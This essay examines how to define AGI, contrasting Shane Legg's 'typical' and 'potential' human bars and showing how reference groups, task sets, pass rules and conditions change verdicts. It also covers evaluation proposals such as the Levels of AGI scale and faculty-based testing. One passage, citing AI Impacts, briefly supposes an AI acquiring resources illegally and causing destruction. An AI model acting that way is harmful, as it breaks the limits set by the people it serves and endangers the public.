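# Defining AGI by what people typically do or by what people can achieve at their best

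## What do "typical" and "potential" mean when AI is compared with people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of thing, such as playing the board game Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the structures of proteins (AlphaFold). Researchers broadly agree on that distinction, but much less on what level of ability AGI requires. People vary enormously, so an AI "as capable as a human" could match an ordinary person or the best mathematician alive.

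How many kinds of task an AI system can do and how well it does them are separate properties. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because generality was the property that mattered. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper usually known by its subtitle, "Levels of AGI", replied that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough to count. If performance matters, a definition of AGI needs a threshold for it, and most people who try to set one compare AI with humans.

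### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, compares AI with people at two levels. He explained them to the presenter Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025). He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Full AGI covers "the full spectrum of what's possible with human cognition", which includes inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. The threshold for minimal AGI is the *typical bar*, and the threshold for full AGI is the *potential bar*. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far beyond human ability in general, is above both. Legg has tried several times to define ASI properly and says that each attempt had some significant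 problem.

"Cognitive" leaves out bodily skill, so an AI that cannot fix a leaking pipe may still qualify under either bar.

Legg argues for setting the bar at what people can typically do by ruling out lower and higher bars. An AI could meet a lower bar while still failing at things we expect people to be able to do. He describes minimal AGI as the point at which an AI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. If the bar were much higher, many people we consider generally intelligent would also fail, so it would be testing for something other than general intelligence.

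How persuasive this argument is depends on what one wants to use the word "AGI" for. Legg wants it to mark the point in history at which machines belong in a similar category to human minds, and the ordinary person is the right comparison for that purpose. Somebody who cares about AGI because of its possible effects on science or the economy has less reason to accept the argument. Legg concedes that the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein, and that an AI that reaches the typical level need not revolutionise the world.

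The potential bar exists because a laboratory might build an AI that does everything people typically do without knowing some of the recipes and algorithms behind extraordinary work. Only an AI that also produced such work would show that its builders had fully reached human-level AI.

Any system that meets the potential bar also meets the typical one, because ordinary abilities are part of the full human spectrum. But an AI may not acquire the ordinary abilities first. Legg describes the systems of late 2025 as having a *jagged profile*, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. They spoke about 150 languages, which nobody does, but were poor at learning a new skill over an extended period. They were also unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when the bigger one was further away, and they had trouble counting the lines that met at one point of a diagram.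 An AI can therefore do things that no human can and still miss the typical bar, because failing at one ordinary task is enough to miss it.

That strictness is also why Legg distrusts short lists of achievements. Fry asked him about some popular ones, including Humanity's Last Exam and a challenge to turn $100,000 into a million dollars. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare systems) with about 2,500 questions. Legg pointed out that plenty of people would struggle with the money challenge, while a trading algorithm might manage it and be able to do nothing else. For any particular set of tasks, somebody could build a system that does them all and still fails at something basic. He proposes testing a system on a very large set of tasks, then deliberately searching for failures.

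### Why people are the yardstick at all

Legg's original definition did not refer to people. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which the Cognitive Revolution podcast rebroadcast as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models*, he gave the same "typically do" bar and explained how he had come to it.

His 2008 thesis proposed a purely mathematical measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum of its performance across the infinite set of environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment's simplicity depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. That length depends on which machine the program is written for, called the "reference machine", and the theory doesn't specify one. Using a different reference machine changes the weights, which can change how two agents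 compare. The measure is also uncomputable, so nobody could run it as a test.

The choice of standard is open, and Legg chose human intelligence because it certainly exists, it has transformed the world, and we know it at first hand. Machines that matched it would also matter economically, philosophically and historically.

Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". On a scale of all possible minds he is right, and nothing in Legg's mathematics contradicts him. Legg's case rests on what matters to human beings, but his reasons support different bars. His philosophical reason, that machines would have joined our category, fits the ordinary person. His economic reason concerns the cognitive tasks that people do for a living, many of which take years of training that the ordinary person has not had. The human level is also a wide range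 rather than a single point, so both bars can be called human-level.

### From the name of a field to a threshold

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races, contains the earliest known use of the term. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military role that otherwise needs a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud's examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. These are jobs for trained people, so his standard was somewhat above what a typical adult can do.

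Gubrud also thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it. A machine does not tire, has immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. If he was right, an AI that barely matched typical human performance on each task might have much larger effects than a comparison with one ordinary person suggests.

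Legg and Goertzel did not know of this paper when they arrived at the same words. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared under that title in 2005, though Morris and colleagues date the term's spread among computer scientists to 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He was less happy with "general" taken literally, since every real intelligence handles some kinds of problem better than others.

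Legg meant "AGI" as the name of a field of study, the old ambition of building thinking machines, at a time when most AI programs did a single job such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive. On the Google DeepMind podcast, he said the term had shifted from a field to "a category of artifacts" and then needed a definition, which he had not supplied. Predicting when AGI will arrive requires a more precise definition than naming a field does. Legg thinks it may have been a mistake not to define the term early.

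OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others define it by the upheaval they expect it to cause. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

Forecasts of AGI can differ because people define it differently. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened, and a group's median is the middle one of its members' dates. Legg's median for minimal AGI is 2028. He says that when someone tells him AGI is fifteen or twenty years away, he often finds that they define it differently from him, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen.

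Usage varies even inside Google DeepMind. Co-founder Demis Hassabis said in February 2026 that the bar for AGI remains high because a system would have to integrate the full range of human cognitive capabilities, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). That is close to what Legg calls full AGI, but Hassabis calls it simply AGI. In September 2026 both men became directors of the company's new DeepMind Institute. In the institute's launch essay, AGI means AI with every cognitive ability that the human brain has, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). This could mean everything an ordinary brain does or everything any brain has ever done. Legg stood by his forecast for "minimal" AGI that week, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

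### Three senses of "potential"

"Potential", like "AGI", has no settled meaning. It can refer to the best that human minds achieve, to what a person could do with training, or to what an AI could do if somebody put it to use.

The last of these is about the machine, not about how high the human bar should be. Morris and colleagues include "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among their six principles for defining AGI. They give the example of defining AGI as AI that has replaced a certain share of human labour. Under that definition, no system could be called AGI until firms had adopted it, and laws, ethical worries or public reluctance might delay adoption for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. If AGI means that a system is capable of replacing that labour, a demonstration is enough. Someone who accepts this principle can hold either of Legg's bars.

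Legg defines full AGI in the human-best sense, and from here on "potential bar" refers only to that sense. This bar compares an AI with human cognition as a whole. No single person would pass, because nobody both writes symphonies like Mozart and does physics like Einstein.

Human potential could also plausibly mean what people can learn to do. Most adults cannot interpret an X-ray or hold a conversation in Finnish, but many could after enough study. On this view the standard is much less extraordinary, because a mind is general if it can acquire skills it does not yet have. The roboticist Murray Shanahan similarly defined AGI in 2015 as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality.

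An AI's result can depend on whether we test what it can do now or how well it learns. An AI that had the skills of every existing profession but could not learn a new one would score very well on any list of present-day tasks and fail Shanahan's definition. One that knew very little but learned as readily as a person would score poorly on the list but meet the definition. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, leans towards judging AI by how it learns. He says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

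Learning cannot belong to the potential bar alone, though, because people also typically learn. Legg counted weak continual learning among the reasons the AI of 2025 fell short of *minimal* AGI. He observed that nobody expects a new employee to know the whole job on the first day, but they do have to learn it over time. Two months later, Hassabis made a similar complaint about systems that developers train, freeze and then release.

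Training also affects the typical bar through the choice of people to compare with. Researchers often state performance as a percentile, the percentage of a group whose results a given result equals or beats, so the 50th percentile is the middle of the group. Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent AGI" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and they place Legg's "typically do" definition at that level. For each task, they compare the system only with adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge an AI's written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes little difference for reading a street map. But for reading an X-ray, the middle of the group is a practising professional, so "typical" performance is a level that most people could reach only after years of training.

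## What must be decided before "human-level" can be tested?

Testing whether an AI is "human-level" requires four choices. The *reference group* is the people whose results count, such as all adults or practising doctors. The *task set* is the work that both the people and the AI do. The *pass rule* turns the results on many tasks into one verdict. The *conditions* are the time, money, tools and training that each side gets. Legg's two definitions narrow down the reference group and the task set, and the one based on what people typically do also implies a strict pass rule. Neither definition specifies the conditions.

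Companies' definitions tend to leave even more open. Google's refers to "most cognitive tasks" and OpenAI's to "most economically valuable work", while Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as matching people "at all tasks". Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that each could mean a comparison with the best human at a task, a randomly selected human or an average of all humanity.

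### One system, five verdicts

A hypothetical AI system summarises reports, checks accounts, translates letters from Finnish and interprets chest X-rays. Its testers compare it on each task with adults who already have the relevant skill. They allow twenty minutes per item, and the system passes if it reaches the median on every task. It reaches the 85th percentile on summaries, the 70th on accounts and the 90th on translation, but only the 35th on X-rays, so it fails. The table shows what happens if the testers change one of these four choices at a time.

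| Choice changed | New test | System's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Skilled adults, four tasks, median on every task, twenty minutes | 35th percentile on X-rays | Fail |
| Reference group | All adults, with or without the skill | 87th percentile or higher on every task | Pass |
| Task set | No X-rays | 70th percentile on its weakest task | Pass |
| Pass rule | Average percentile of at least 50 | Average of 70 | Pass |
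| Conditions | One minute per X-ray | 60th percentile on X-rays, because hurried radiologists make more mistakes | Pass |

The system is the same in every row, and each change is defensible. For example, an emergency department might have only a minute for each X-ray, and most adults are not radiologists.

### How real tests make these choices

Real tests differ in the same ways. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They include the education requirement because they want to know how an AI would cope with real situations, which often require abilities that people develop through formal education. Few tests choose their reference group this carefully. According to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level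 AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, AI researchers usually compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. A "human average" from such a group may be well above or below that of the general population.

To choose the task set, we must decide how much of human work an AI has to cover. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, points out that if a few diners insist on being served by a human, AI will never completely replace waiters, but this hardly matters to anything we care about. A definition that required AI to replace people at every useful task would therefore be too strict. AI Impacts also imagines AI replacing all hairdressers by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If that does not count as human-level, AI could put everyone out of work without ever being human-level. If it does count,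 we need to explain why, because customers already prefer many machines to human labour and nobody calls those machines human-level.

Different pass rules can produce very different numbers from the same results. Suppose a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 62.5. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 50. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, is 40. The more weight a mean gives to weak scores, the less a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

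In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied all three to scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities, where 100 stands for the level of a well-educated adult. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a very small positive number, and a different small number would have changed the 16%. The strictest rule of this kind uses only the lowest score. "At least the median on every task" is such a rule, because a system passes only if its worst result reaches the median.

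Conditions matter most when the people in a comparison also use AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, includes six tasks from RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark. Participants had eight hours per task and aimed for the highest score they could get. METR set the human threshold at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

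*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build useful AI agents, went further by letting people use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. The competing agent also ran on Opus 4.8. On most tasks the agent scored below the better of the two people, though neither side was consistently ahead. These results help show what a person can add to the model, but not how the model compares with a person working alone.

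Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions and the same access to external tools. They would also test an AI as a whole, including its harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model will seem more intelligent in a better harness, which is like concluding that a person became more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

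### How many people are typical at everything?

An ordinary person may not meet the standard of "at least the median on every task." By definition, half of the reference group reaches the median on any one task. But if ten abilities are independent, so that a person's score on one doesn't help predict their scores on the others, only 1 person in 1,024 (½ multiplied by itself ten times) reaches the median on all ten.

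People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. If scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share of people above the median on all *n* abilities is exactly 1/(*n* + 1).

To see why, put the median of each ability at zero and write a person's score on ability *i* as

*Xᵢ* = √½ · *G* + √½ · *Eᵢ*

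Here *G* is shared by all of the person's abilities, and *Eᵢ* affects only ability *i*. *G* and all the *E*s are independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) gives the general version of this formula, in which the weights are √ρ and √(1 − ρ) for a correlation of ρ.

The person is above the median on ability *i* if *Xᵢ* is greater than zero, which happens exactly when *G* is greater than −*Eᵢ*. So they are above the median on every ability exactly when *G* is greater than all of −*E*₁, −*E*₂, …, −*Eₙ*. Since the bell curve is symmetric, each −*Eᵢ* has the same distribution as *G*, so these *n* values and *G* are *n* + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that *G* is the largest is 1/(*n* + 1).

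For ten abilities this is 1 person in 11, and for a hundred it is 1 in 101. Being typical at everything is rare.

A correlation of 0.5 is, if anything, slightly high. Psychologists typically attribute 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a cognitive test to a factor that all such tests share, which corresponds to correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 in this simple model. If correlations were higher, more people would pass. At 0.8, the same kind of calculation gives about 23% of people for ten abilities and 11% for a hundred. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that for correlations *ρ* above 0.5, the share shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(1 − 1/ρ) as the number of abilities *n* grows. A longer list of tasks therefore always excludes more people, but more slowly when abilities are closely related.

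Lowering the bar for each task helps less than one might expect. Suppose 95% of people can do each task and the correlations are again 0.5. About 75% of people would then pass all of ten tasks, but only about 44% would pass all of a hundred. Changing the pass rule makes a much bigger difference. If a person only needed an average score above the median average, half of people would pass, however many tasks there were.

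The US Air Force ran into a similar problem with body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) searched the measurements of 4,063 airmen for men who were roughly average on ten dimensions that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average on a dimension if he fell within about the middle 30% of the group. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Only 302 of those also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had an average sleeve length. Two men were left after nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth. Daniels's test was stricter than a requirement to reach the median, since a man could fail it by being too big as well as too small, but it shows how quickly a list of individually modest requirements can exclude everyone.

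Doctors face a similar problem when they give a patient a series of cognitive tests to look for the effects of a head injury. *Results of scoping review do not support mild traumatic brain injury being associated with a high incidence of chronic cognitive impairment* warns against reading too much into one bad result, because healthy people very commonly get at least one low score, and more often when they take more tests. Some of those low scores reflect a moment's distraction or a misunderstood instruction. An AI tested once on each of many tasks could fail for similarly uninteresting reasons.

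### Should a definition of AGI exclude most people?

One popular argument, close to Legg's own case for the typical bar, is that AGI should not have to match the best human performance, because a test that most people fail cannot be a test of general intelligence. People who make this argument usually have in mind definitions on which AGI can do anything that any human can do. Such a definition requires genius, since "any human" includes Einstein, even though it sounds like a description of ordinary competence. They also worry that if the bar is that high, people will keep hearing that AGI is a long way off while AI becomes powerful enough to change their lives.

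But the argument also counts against a typical bar that requires at least median performance on every task, since about ten in eleven people would fall below the median on at least one task in a list of only ten. Anyone who accepts the argument should either choose a pass rule that allows some weaknesses or include only tasks that almost everyone can do.

The opposing view starts from what people expected AGI to do. Most of us could not do the work that drives science and industry, and the people who do it could not do one another's jobs. An AI that replaced a hospital's radiologists, accountants and interpreters would have to match each group at its own work. It would have to be as capable as a composite of many people, which no individual is. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* extends this idea to the top of the human range, defining "full" AGI as having the kind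 of intelligence that a large collection of top experts would have if we could combine them.

I think both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. One is whether a mind is general, and the other is whether a single system could replace a whole workforce. Replacing a workforce would take a composite of many people's skills, but that composite would not have to meet the potential bar. Most radiologists are not the best radiologist, so a composite of median professionals would be enough to replace most staff. A hospital could also replace everyone without using a general system, by buying a separate specialised system for each job.

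A possible compromise is to compare an AI with the median person after both have had the same training. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so the median person today is a very low bar, but the median person after a month of lessons would be a reasonable one. The length of the training must then be decided for each skill, because a month is enough for chess but far too short for radiology.

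### "Human-level" can mean superhuman, and it can mean unaffordable

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the term "human-level" misleads people, partly because an AI's skills may develop at different rates (*At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, 2015). By the time it acquires the last human skill, it will be far better than people at many of the others. Her example was arithmetic, at which any human-level AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than a human.

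The invented system from earlier fails the every-task rule because of its performance on X-rays. When it reaches the median on X-rays, it will still be at or above the 90th percentile of skilled translators, unless it gets worse at translation. The first AI to satisfy an every-task rule would therefore not resemble a typical person, even if the rule required only typical performance on each task. The more uneven its abilities, the bigger its advantage would be on the tasks where it did best.

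AI Impacts prefers to define human-level AI as "at least as good as a human" rather than as roughly competitive with a person overall, which would let an AI's strengths make up for its weaknesses. It rejects the second definition because it is hard to say what "competitive" means. A company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but that does not make the microscope a superhuman mind. AI Impacts also warns that the effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before an AI technically qualifies. I find this warning more important than the choice of label, because an AI that still fails at one minor task might already be able to do most of what makes human-level AI worth worrying about.

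Grace also points out that "human-level" can refer to a machine that does what people do at any price, or to one that does it for no more than a person would charge. A laboratory could build the expensive machine years before anyone could afford to use it widely. Suppose an AI that replaced one worker cost $10 billion a year to run, and the worker earned $100,000 a year. The AI would cost 100,000 times as much as the worker. If its cost halved every year, it would take about seventeen years to become competitive. If its cost fell tenfold every year, it would take five.

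According to AI Impacts, the relevant cost of human-level AI depends on the question. If the question is how people will react to such an AI, or whether it might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction, it matters whether the AI exists at any cost. For wages, employment and economic growth, it has to be about as cheap as a human worker. Some definitions include this requirement, such as one that researchers have used in surveys, under which machines have to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A very expensive demonstration could satisfy Legg's wording, which does not mention money, but fail the survey definition.

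### Is "human-level" a real property at all?

Some critics doubt that there is anything definite to test for. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is only a "sociological comparison" and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. People differ too much in culture, education and access to tools for "a human" to be a clear standard. Even a representative human, he says, would not be general in any formal sense, because people are adapted to a narrow range of situations and are very bad at, for instance, large-scale arithmetic.

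Majumdar proposes that any claim about AGI should specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. He then proves that the same agent can count as AGI for one mixture of tasks and not for another. If an agent is good at one task and bad at another, and the required performance lies between its two results, it will pass a test made up entirely of the first task and fail one made up entirely of the second. So in his framework, "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the mixture.

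The proof is correct, but it shows only that we have to choose a task set, which is a weaker conclusion than its tone suggests. Some choices are still better than others. A test made up entirely of X-rays, for example, would be a poor test of general intelligence. Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mixture can turn a pass into a fail, but this is true only of an agent that is already close to the failure rate his definition tolerates. His proof works by giving a task the agent cannot do a larger share of the test than that rate. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, and the agent currently fails on none, more than 5% of the test has to change.

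Testers can answer his complaint that "human" is not a clear standard by specifying which people they mean. Once they have chosen a sample and recorded its results on a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions, "at least the median" is as precise as any other number. His other complaint, that people are not general in a mathematical sense, is true but does not affect either of Legg's bars, because Legg's reasons for choosing people as the standard do not depend on people being able to solve every kind of problem.

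Other measurements also depend on conventions. Romero and colleagues note that the metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and that temperature scales use the freezing and boiling points of water. They want to measure cognitive abilities against a similar reference point, the world's population. On the scale they started from, each additional level of difficulty means a tenfold drop in the share of people who could answer a question. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate how the world's population would do from the results of groups that researchers have tested. They checked this method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made only small errors. This is encouraging, but estimating results for the whole world is harder than estimating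 them for a single sample.

A different objection is that the word "AGI" does harm even when individual researchers define it carefully. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same term wrongly assume that they share a goal. It cites reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter contains no such profit threshold. Legg and Hassabis use the term differently even though both work at Google DeepMind, which suggests that the problem exists even among close colleagues.

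Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that better definitions would not fully solve the problem, though they credit Morris and colleagues with separating the different things that people disagree about. They argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong cultural associations that people will go on projecting their hopes and fears onto AGI however it is defined. They also think that AI research should have many specific goals instead of one big one.

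They are probably right that the details of a definition get lost, since a headline like "AGI by 2028" has no room for a reference group and a pass rule. But they mainly object to AGI as the goal of a research field, and someone who rejects that goal can still want to know when AI will be able to do what a typical person can. Their first recommendation, that researchers be much more specific about what they mean, is also what the four choices require.

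A bar doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Most countries treat people as adults at eighteen, although nobody changes much on that birthday, because a society needs some way to decide who can sign a contract. Keep the Future Human defends its own levels of AI on similar grounds. It agrees that there is no single "human level" but argues that we need names for thresholds that matter to society, even if the names simplify things. The imprecision matters more the closer a system is to the bar. A pocket calculator is not human-level under any sensible combination of the four choices. The invented system failed one test and passed four slightly different ones, so we learn very little from hearing it called "human-level" unless we also know which test it took.

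## How would one show that an AI does what people typically can?

On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg proposed testing a system for minimal AGI in two phases. First, the AI takes a battery of perhaps thousands of tests for which the testers already know how people typically perform. If it falls short of that level on any test, it is not AGI. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. Team members may look inside the system and do whatever else they like with it. If they find even one such task, the AI fails. If they find none, Legg would accept that, for most practical purposes, the AI has reached the typical human level.

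### Why passing thousands of tests is not enough

Even a very long battery of tests leaves a lot untested. Suppose testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from everything that people can typically do, and a system passes them all. A system that fails one such task in a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times), so the testers could be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand. But people can do an enormous number of ordinary things, so a system with a failure rate of one in two thousand could still fail at many of them. A real battery is also weaker evidence than a random draw, because testers choose tasks that occur to them and developers can train a system on similar ones.

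People searching for an AI's failures can follow up any sign of weakness and invent tasks that no developer has prepared for. Legg imagines a future system that can play a card game you have just made up and taught it. A team could invent dozens of such games, but it would also have to try them on people. The AI would clearly have failed if it couldn't learn a game that 95% of adults learned in an afternoon. If only 55% of adults managed it, it would be unclear whether people can "typically" learn the game. At one point Legg speaks of basic things that we would expect "almost anybody" to be able to do, which would exclude the harder game. That reading also makes his strict rule fairer, since very few people reach the median at everything.

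If a rule allows no failures, an AI could also fail because of careless mistakes. Suppose an AI can do all 3,000 tasks but makes a mistake on one attempt in a thousand. If it tries each task once, it has a 95% chance of failing the battery, and a careful person might do no better. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task. Testers would therefore need to have the AI attempt each task many times and compare its error rate with people's.

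A fruitless search is stronger evidence if the searchers were skilled. Legg did not say who should choose the team, and a developer that hired its own searchers would have an incentive not to hire very good ones. Developers can also fix whatever weakness a team finds and submit the system again. If the system passes on the tenth attempt, it may have become general, or its developers may have fixed only the weaknesses found in the first nine. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a new search by people with new ideas.

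Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, also treat failure as easier to prove than success. To show that a system is not AGI at a given level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They think any undiscovered failures would eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

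### Five levels of performance

Legg's test gives a yes or no answer, while Morris and colleagues use a scale so that people can describe progress towards AGI without arguing about a single threshold. They apply the same levels to narrow systems and general ones. The examples in this table are theirs and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
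| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
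| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (such a system would be ASI) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

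From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. One practical reason for this, which the writer Benjamin Todd gives in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers do not hire people at random, so beating a randomly selected person isn't very interesting. Level 1 uses unskilled people instead, so the range of ability it covers varies from task to task. Nearly every adult can read a bus timetable, so an unskilled reader does almost as well as a typical skilled one. In translation from Finnish, an unskilled person can do almost nothing, while the typical skilled person may be a professional. An AI anywhere between the two would count as level 1, or Emerging.

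Morris and colleagues do not say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably less than 100%, because people are also inconsistent and we still consider them generally intelligent. This seems to conflict with their remark that testers can rule out a level by finding things that people typically do and the system cannot. The two statements are compatible if only failures at ordinary tasks count against the system, but somebody would have to decide which tasks are ordinary. They also leave open whether certain tasks should be compulsory. The most likely candidates are what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help and working out what other people believe.

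The result can also depend on who operates the AI. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, since its pictures are better than most people could draw. They suspect it may be only Competent in everyday use, because most users don't know how to write the instructions that produce its best pictures. A laboratory testing its own system would presumably use people who know how to write such instructions.

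### Testing abilities instead of tasks

Since nobody can test every task, it would help to find a small number of abilities on which many tasks depend. Psychologists have spent decades looking for such abilities in people, and Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, used that research to divide cognition into ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
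- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Each faculty covers many narrower abilities, some of them very ordinary. Memory, for example, includes remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop and forgetting outdated information.

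An evaluation would have three stages. First, the AI attempts a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and each should isolate a particular ability as far as possible. The testers should keep the tasks private, or "held out", because an AI that has already seen the answers may only be remembering them. Independent auditors should check the tasks and the results. Second, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the testers calculate the percentage of those adults the AI outperforms on each faculty. They report the ten percentages with estimates of uncertainty, without combining them into a single score.

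The paper describes three possible results but sets no threshold for AGI. An AI that scores below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. One that scores above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues say that an AI that lags behind people on even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence, but they do not say that keeping up on all ten would be enough.

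They describe an AI above the median on every faculty as matching the abilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half differs from one faculty to the next. Suppose an AI scores exactly at the median on all ten faculties, and people's scores have the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier. Only about one person in eleven would score below the AI on every faculty, and about one in eleven would score above it on every faculty. The other nine in eleven would do better than the AI on some faculties and worse on others.

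A good profile could also hide failures that Legg's test would catch. Burnell and colleagues note that the simplest way to score a faculty is to average the results of its tasks. An AI with superhuman knowledge of facts might then score well above the median on memory even if it never remembered the milk. They mention more sophisticated statistical methods, but any single score for memory has to give some weight to each of its parts.

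A bigger uncertainty is whether human faculties are the right way to divide up an AI's abilities. If a person reasons well about one kind of problem, we can expect them to do fairly well on others, so we can learn a lot from a few reasoning tests. An AI's abilities may not be correlated in this way. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that researchers still need to find out how well each faculty predicts performance on real work. They say that testing faculties is no substitute for testing an AI on the job it is meant to do.

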